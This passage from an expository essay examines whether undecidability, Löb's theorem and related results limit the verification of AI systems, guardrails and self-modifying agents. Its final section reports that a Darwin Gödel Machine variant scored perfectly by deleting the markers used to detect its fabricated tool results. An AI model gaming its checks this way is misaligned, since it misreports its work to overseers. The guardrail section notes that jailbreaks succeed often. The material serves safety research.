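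The paper goes further and claims that, under the same assumptions, no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct for every safe program.

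The claim is true for some other modifications. Suppose patients are numbered, and the successor stops answering from the first patient the original program rates "urgent". If a triage program answers for every patient, its successor is safe only if the original never returns "urgent", and no algorithm can decide this for every such program. So designers have to look at the particular modification they plan to allow.

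Gumbau Mezquita also considers using one AI system to supervise another. The paper argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can observe only part of that system's behaviour, while an equally general one needs its own supervisor, and so on endlessly. The claim about weaker supervisors assumes that they judge a program by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such set, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly on others, so this is a fair warning about testing. But a proof checker reads the program's text and a proof, so even a small checker can confirm a claim about infinitely many inputs to a program far more complicated than itself.

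### A program that contradicts its verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- **Accurate**: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- **Trusted**: some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level**: whenever a person can prove the solution to a problem, the system can solve that problem too.

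Let A be a system that determines whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they stop on every input. In the simplest case, A itself always stops and involves no chance. Now consider this program G, which runs A on G's own text:

```
if A(G) = "well-behaved":
    loop for ever
else:
    return 0
```

If A returns "well-behaved" for G, G loops for ever and A is wrong, so an accurate A never returns that answer. G therefore takes the second branch, returns 0 and stops, which makes it well-behaved. People who trust A can prove this by following the same argument, but A has to abstain.

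The human proof depends on the assumption that A is accurate. Without it, people can prove only "if A is accurate, G is well-behaved", and the theorem doesn't prevent A from proving that too. But A can't go on to report that G is well-behaved. If A is inaccurate and does return "well-behaved", G runs for ever and the human conclusion is false. People reach their answer by accepting an extra assumption, so the result doesn't show that they reason better than A.

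A second AI system that trusts A could solve the problem in the same way. We can also replace A with a panel of human experts and have G loop forever if the panel calls it well-behaved. An accurate panel can't give the right answer either, but an outsider who trusts the panel can. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's disputed argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are more capable than machines.

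The general proof also covers systems that may run forever or use chance. In that proof, G receives a supposed record of a run of A and checks whether each step is valid, instead of running A itself. Other versions deal with harmful behaviour, and with systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

The problem remains when there is a time limit. Suppose a program runs A to check whether the program itself will run for more than T steps. If A answers yes, the program stops at once; otherwise it loops for ever. An accurate A can't answer yes much before step T, because the program would then stop early and the answer would be wrong. So A must either abstain or use almost all of the T steps. Yet somebody who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within T steps, even if T is a trillion.

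A single unsolved problem is enough for a system to fail the definition of "human-level". Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest that programs that refer to the system may not be implausible once such systems are general-purpose tools. That is reasonable, since a lot of software already calls AI models. But while a normal program might use a verifier's verdict to decide whether to install an update, there is no reason for it to misbehave because the verifier approved it. Developers could also extend A to handle G, although the extended system would then have a new G.

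The theorem has fairly mild implications for safety. It implies that a trusted system must abstain on some problems that people can solve, which adds slightly to the drawbacks of abstention. An accurate system is still possible, since one that always abstains is accurate.

### NIST's theorem about guardrails

Guardrails are the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests to an AI system. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presents a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every harmful prompt. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The following month, NIST said in a news release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its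 rules.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It chooses a number n and considers this statement about a prompt x that the policy blocks:

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement is true for all but finitely many of them.
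2. Suppose a checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. Then we can write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part has 50,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 50,020 bits.
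4. The program outputs x but is much shorter than n bits, so the statement about x is false. A checker that accepts only true statements therefore can't accept this statement for any x.

So there are truths that the checker can't confirm, as the theorem claims. But they are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails stop it. The policy already blocks every prompt in the proof, so the proof doesn't produce one that gets through.

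The theorem applies to a policy that blocks every prompt, because that policy blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no harmful prompt can evade it. Such a policy is useless, but the same can happen with a more useful system. Suppose a help desk program rejects questions of more than 1,000 characters and can answer the rest only with one of 200 replies that its staff have approved. The theorem applies because the program also blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no question can make it give an unapproved answer.

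Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev adds a theorem for finite sets of prompts. Its proof has two further problems. In one case, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as a success because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but proving the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm.

The other problem is the size of the search program. Its fixed part has to include the guardrails, because it determines which prompts they block. A limit of one million tokens (word fragments), at four characters each, allows prompts of about 32 million bits. If the guardrails include a neural network with a billion 8-bit numbers, the search program is more than 8 billion bits long. A program that contains the prompt and prints it is much shorter, so the contradiction in step 4 does not arise.

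NIST's advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem. NIST recommends that organisations employ red teams to look for weaknesses before attackers find them, update guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. Experience supports this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, and points out that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a filter often can't determine what a request means.

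### Worst cases and restricted systems

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) brings many of these results together. One result it cites comes closer to what Vassilev wanted to show because it concerns harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the result is about these specially constructed models.

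Großmann also reports results that Agarwal published in 2026. Deciding whether a feed-forward network has a non-trivial alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and current verifiers still settle many questions about particular networks. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a proof based on a program's text, because such a proof isn't a set of observations.

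Großmann grants that these are worst-case results, that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He claims only that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment when a system may face any situation. He is less careful in summarizing Alfonseca and colleagues, who he says showed that no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem is about all programs and inputs, so it doesn't show that any particular action is unpredictable.

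Großmann's more convincing arguments don't use undecidability. One is that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 50 million times a day, it fails about 50 times a day. These failures are also a reason to want a proof where one is possible, since a proof covers the rare cases too.

The other argument is that a group of individually safe systems may not be safe, which is also a problem for the proposal to build AI from verified parts. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a set of written principles from Anthropic. Groups of agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that such experiments don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

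### From every verifier to every system

Most of the undecidability arguments have the same gap. They prove that every verifier fails on some system, but showing that advanced AI can't be guaranteed safe would require proving that every verifier fails on every advanced AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita try to close the gap by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent system is as hard to analyse as an arbitrary program, because it can run any program. But the computer with two lamps can also run any program, and its limits are easy to prove.

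The arguments do rule out a public authority that could take any finished AI system and always determine correctly whether it is safe. An authority would have to reject some safe systems, leave some cases undecided, or restrict which systems developers may submit. It could also require developers to supply a proof with each system. Passing a finite set of tests would not guarantee that a system is safe on all other inputs.

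Several of the papers also identify a real obstacle but attribute it to the wrong theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that a system that acts on the whole world is hard to verify, but this is because engineers lack an accurate model of the world. Vassilev is right that nobody can list every way to phrase a harmful request, but the difficulty there is that engineers have no exact definition of "harmful". An algorithm that solved the halting problem would not give them that model or that definition.

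## Can a system prove that its own reasoning, or its successor's, is sound?

Designers can require a system to prove that each change to its own program is safe before making it. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old version needs grounds for relying on them. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. It implies that a consistent theory can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the theory proves it.

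### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory to which Gödel's second theorem applies, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", which arithmetic can express. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

For example, let φ be "this triage program never returns 'routine' at 39 degrees or above". Before anyone has looked for a proof of φ, it would be useful if T could prove that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove φ.

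The theorem's proof uses three facts about □:

- **Fact A**: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can reproduce the finite check of a proof.
- **Fact B**: T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because two proofs can be joined into one.
- **Fact C**: T proves □φ → □□φ, which is Fact A carried out inside T.

Gödel's diagonal method also supplies a statement L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

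1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by Facts A and B.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by Fact B.
4. □L → □φ, from line 3, because □L implies □□L by Fact C.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, from line 5 and the other half of the equivalence.
7. □L, from line 6 by Fact A.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "T is consistent" means the same as □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

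*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that a proof system can prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement. Such a system can still be reliable. Most mathematicians believe that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, and they can add this belief to it as new axioms. The resulting theory is stronger but has the same limitation for its own proofs.

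Löb's theorem is also a problem for common logics of knowledge and belief. In many logics of knowledge, □φ means "the agent knows φ", and □φ → φ is an axiom because nobody can know a falsehood. Once the agent can form self-referential statements like L, Löb's argument proves every statement. Many logics of belief require only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but this requirement can be written as □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, from which Löb's argument proves 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) concludes that these logics are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves and proposes two replacements.

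Löb's theorem can also be used to show that programs will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses programs that can read each other's code. One of them, DupocBot(k), searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a length limit set by k. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, the programs' code implies that both will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they do. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, then guarantees that such a proof exists for every sufficiently large k, so both programs find it and cooperate.

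### Why a checker's soundness needs a stronger theory

Suppose a program C checks proofs in a formal system T. Engineers can often prove within T that C accepts a proof only if every line is an axiom of T or follows from earlier lines by one of T's rules. This is an ordinary claim about a program, and trying to prove it can expose bugs in C.

If a theory T is consistent, it cannot be proved within T that its proof checker C never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Because C accepts all valid proofs, such a result would imply that T is consistent, which a consistent T cannot prove. The proof therefore needs extra axioms, as it did for the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, and proving the enlarged theory consistent requires still more.

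### An agent that builds its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. The paper calls an agent "tiling" if the agent approves building agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A acts only when T proves that the action is safe. A considers building agent B, which would follow the same rule with the same theory. A doesn't know what B will do, because B may be faster or have information that A lacks. A can prove only that B will choose some action b for which T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, A needs

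□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every action b that B might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it proves that action safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove even harmful actions safe. So A can approve B only by finding safety proofs for all of B's possible actions in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of building B.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has studied this problem under the name "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines it as reasoning about systems, especially ones similar to yourself, whose exact outputs you can't predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and so had good reason to believe it would play to win. MIRI's *New report*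 (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions without predicting exactly what they will do.

### Why a chain of weaker theories runs out

A can avoid the obstacle by giving B a weaker theory. Let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and for each n, let PA(n+1) be PA(n) with the added axiom "PA(n) is consistent".

Consistency is enough if the agents and their environment are modelled as a computation and "safe" means that no step of it causes harm. As with safety proofs about programs, a consistent theory then never proves a harmful action safe. An agent that can prove PA(2) consistent can therefore rely on its safety proofs. Starting from PA(3), this gives the following chain:

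1. The agent with PA(3) can prove PA(2) consistent, so it can build a successor that acts on proofs in PA(2).
2. The agent with PA(2) can build one with PA(1).
3. The agent with PA(1) can build one with PA(0).
4. The agent with PA(0) can't prove PA(0) consistent, so it can't approve a successor with the same theory.

The last agent could continue for a while with fragments of Peano arithmetic, because Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, but agents using these fragments face the same problem. Starting with PA(1000) only allows more generations. An agent could even start with PA(ω), which combines the axioms of PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on, but its successor would have to use PA(n) for some n, which leaves only n further steps down to PA(0). Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although self-improvement should make agents more capable.

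### Chains that don't run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe two constructions in which the chain never ends. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that in these constructions no agent's deductive power falls below a level chosen at the start. One way to do this is to count down from a number that probably doesn't exist.

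List all proofs in the set theory ZF, and let x be the position of the first one that ends in 0 = 1, if there is one. Let T(n) be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "if x exists, PA(x − n) is consistent". Then T(n) can prove that T(n + 1) is consistent, because there are only two cases:

- **If x doesn't exist**, ZF is consistent. ZF proves that every PA(k) is consistent, so it proves all the axioms of T(n + 1), which must then be consistent too.
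- **If x exists**, the added axiom of T(n + 1) amounts to "PA(x − n − 1) is consistent". PA(x − n) therefore contains all of T(n + 1), and PA(x − n) is consistent by the added axiom of T(n).

T(n) can check the first n proofs on the list to confirm that x is greater than n. If ZF is consistent, the countdown has no starting number and the chain can continue forever. Each theory is still weaker than the previous one, but all of them include Peano arithmetic. The drawbacks are that the added axiom is artificial and that people's confidence in the whole chain depends on their belief that ZF is consistent.

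The other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives all the agents the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its added axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, that statement is also true of κ − 1. An agent that must prove no harm will occur in the next κ steps can use one step to build a copy of itself and rely on the copy's proofs for the remaining κ − 1. But the theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. People outside the system have to supply the argument that κ can be as large as they like.

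Weaver also considers letting the successor prove theorems but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. The restriction makes the problem easier, but the successor then assists the first agent instead of replacing it.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implement the step from "φ is provable" to φ in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They assume that a "large cardinal" exists, an infinite size too large for standard set theory to prove that there is one, so that they can build a model of HOL within HOL, a structure in which everything that HOL proves is true. They also ensure that φ has the same meaning inside and outside the model. The step is valid for proofs that don't use the new assumption. An extension for systems that replace themselves requires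 an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation raised difficulties not apparent from the theory, especially with HOL's polymorphism, which allows one theorem to cover many types of object.

Complete self-trust would also be undesirable. Suppose somebody has to press a button eventually, and each day's agent can press it or leave it to the next day's agent. Let φ be "somebody will press the button". By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove □φ → φ could also prove φ, and might conclude that it can leave the button alone. If every agent reasons this way, nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

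### Replacing proofs with probabilities

An agent could instead act on probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a hypothetical "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that revises a numerical estimate as it receives arguments. If the estimator trusted itself, it could revise its estimate on learning that a convincing argument exists, without seeing that argument. The paper finds that Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but doesn't provide such an estimator.

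**Logical induction**, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. The traders are efficient programs that buy and sell in response to the prices. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

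Suppose the market offers shares in "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" for every n, and a tenth of these digits are sevens, in no pattern that an efficient program can detect. If the price stays at 30 cents, a trader can sell a share for each n and gain about 20 cents per share on average. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has had time to calculate.

A logical inductor also gains some confidence in the consistency of its underlying theory. The probability it assigns to there being no contradiction among proofs up to a given length approaches 1, even if that length grows very quickly. The probability it assigns to full consistency never reaches 1 or 0, provided the theory is consistent and doesn't wrongly prove itself inconsistent. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the inductor gains confidence without a proof. However, the guarantees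 hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. The main theorem concerns a form of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses whichever response to its current situation looks best according to its original beliefs. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies it. The agent needs to know the rule by which it will choose its later actions, but not which actions it will take.

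The assumptions are demanding. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, and there must be no coordination problems between the agent's own decisions. For example, suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, but forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again, although a different decision rule would have earned it more.

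The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They say logical induction doesn't yet provide what their agent needs, partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't rule out self-modification by an agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and not.

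*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about estimates. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, a self-modification can appear better than the alternatives by at most ε. Under further assumptions about learning, the average error tends to zero, but mistakes may still continue forever. For example, an agent that errs only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 errors in its first million rounds. A single error could matter if it leads to a permanent change. One version of the theorem also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of its ordinary actions, which could be dangerous.

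Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents lose little by giving up proofs about their environment, because such proofs depend on arbitrary prior probabilities and are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good argument about predictions of the outside world, but it is much weaker for claims about the successor's code, which the agent can examine.

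### Turing's ordinal logics

In 1939 Turing studied what happens if mathematicians keep adding the consistency statements that their theories can't prove. One such sequence begins with PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on. It continues with PA(ω), then PA(ω + 1), which adds "PA(ω) is consistent", and further stages numbered by larger infinite ordinals. Turing called these systems ordinal logics.

Turing proved that every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass this mechanical test" has a proof at some stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that a stronger principle extends this to every true statement of arithmetic. At each stage, he adds for every property φ the statement "for every number n, if the theory so far proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true".

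This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because no algorithm can list exactly the valid stages. Specifying an infinite stage requires a notation, which can be a program that lists the stages below it. Turing's proof uses a peculiar program that lists PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on as long as 0, 1, 2 and so on pass the test. Let U be the combination of everything the program lists, and let V be U plus the axiom "U is consistent". If some number fails the test, the program lists V from then on.

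V can then prove that all numbers pass. If a number failed, U would contain V and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, U would be inconsistent, which contradicts V's added axiom.

If all numbers pass, U is PA(ω) with an unusual description. But one can't know that the description is valid without already knowing that all numbers pass. The proof in V therefore gives no independent reason to believe the statement. Feferman's theorem has the same limitation, because no mechanical test can accept every valid notation and reject every invalid one.

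In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use ordinal logics to introduce an argument about human oversight of AI. Turing distinguished the ingenuity needed to work within rules from the intuition needed to accept an extension of them. Li and colleagues argue that the same distinction applies to AI systems, because a system can't make every judgement it needs from its own rules and records. They call the points where outside information or standards enter "anchors", and conclude that systems serving human purposes will always need human judgement to authorise and revise their goals.

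Turing's and Feferman's theorems imply that no machine can recognise every valid notation, but they don't imply that people can, so they don't support the conclusion about humans. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that claiming a human could supply this non-computable ability "requires a separate argument".

The example of missing information doesn't involve anything non-computable either. A monitor that reads only a scientific paper can't tell whether a work in the bibliography exists, since a real and an invented entry can look the same. A program can settle the question by searching the literature. The monitor lacks a fact about the world, and a human who read only the paper would lack it too.

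Their case for human authority is stronger on responsibility. They cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements about fares. Somebody has to decide what a system is for and answer for its actions, but this requirement is legal and moral, and would remain even if a machine could recognise every valid notation.

### Proving one property of a successor

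Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that all of T's proofs are reliable, but T can still prove some things about a successor's program. For example, if a new version of the triage adviser keeps the temperature filter, T can prove that the new version obeys the rule about patients at 39 degrees or above, even if the rest of the program searches for proofs in T.

An agent can also prove within T that its successor will act only on valid proofs in T. It can't conclude within T that the successor's actions will be safe, but people who believe T is sound can draw that conclusion. Designers could therefore have the agent check whether its successor follows this rule, without requiring it to prove that the rule always leads to safe actions.

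*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which a program can change the rules of the interpreter that directly runs it. Each change to the system must come with a proof in Lean that it is a "conservative extension", meaning that it can add new behaviour but must preserve what already worked.

For example, the expression (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) initially has no meaning because 2 is not an operation. The system accepts a change that treats a number in the first position as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A person, a language model or a search program can propose changes, because the system checks the proof and not its source. A program can also change the policy for accepting changes, but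 only if the checker one level up accepts that change.

Gumbau Mezquita's undecidability theorem about self-modification is no obstacle here, because the checker only has to verify the proofs it receives and can reject any change that lacks one. The guarantee is limited, however, because a conservative extension also preserves existing faults and may add harmful new behaviour. The system also relies on the soundness of Lean's logic and kernel.

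### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, requires a proof that each change is beneficial. Hein and Condat (2018), in *Can Machines Design?*, explain how it works. One part of the machine acts in the environment while another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The machine switches to a new program only after it has proved

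u(switching now) > u(not switching now),

where u is the total reward that the machine expects from then on. It can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

A proof of this kind requires axioms about the machine's hardware, its environment and the effects of its actions, so it is only as reliable as those axioms. The value of a rewrite also depends on what the new program will do later. If that program will also act on proofs, Löb's theorem can prevent the machine from proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Hein and Condat report Schmidhuber's view that problems of self-reference are probably irrelevant in most practical applications. That seems plausible for a rewrite that only speeds up a calculation, but less plausible for one that replaces the proof search. The machine continues unchanged when it finds no proof, so it may miss many improvements.

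In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is a coding agent that consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and Python code that the agent can edit. The machine repeats four steps:

1. It selects an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. This agent examines its results on programming tasks and edits its own code.
3. The machine tests the new version on programming tasks.
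4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them.

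These gains were measured, and nobody had to write axioms about the world to get them. But a higher score on a set of tasks doesn't prove that the new version is better on other tasks, or that it has kept any property the tests don't measure. Picking the best of many versions by test score also tends to exaggerate how good the chosen version is.

The tests can also reward the wrong change. Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to reduce cases in which the agent claimed to have used a tool but had made up the result. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them. The experiments' sandboxes and time limits reduced the possible harm from a bad change but did not prevent this one.

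Engineers could combine tests with proofs. They rarely need to prove that a change is beneficial, since they can usually undo a useless one. A proof is more valuable for ruling out something that no version may ever do, such as returning "routine" for a patient at 39 degrees. A checker like Amin's could require that proof for every change, and tests could then determine which of the permitted changes to keep.
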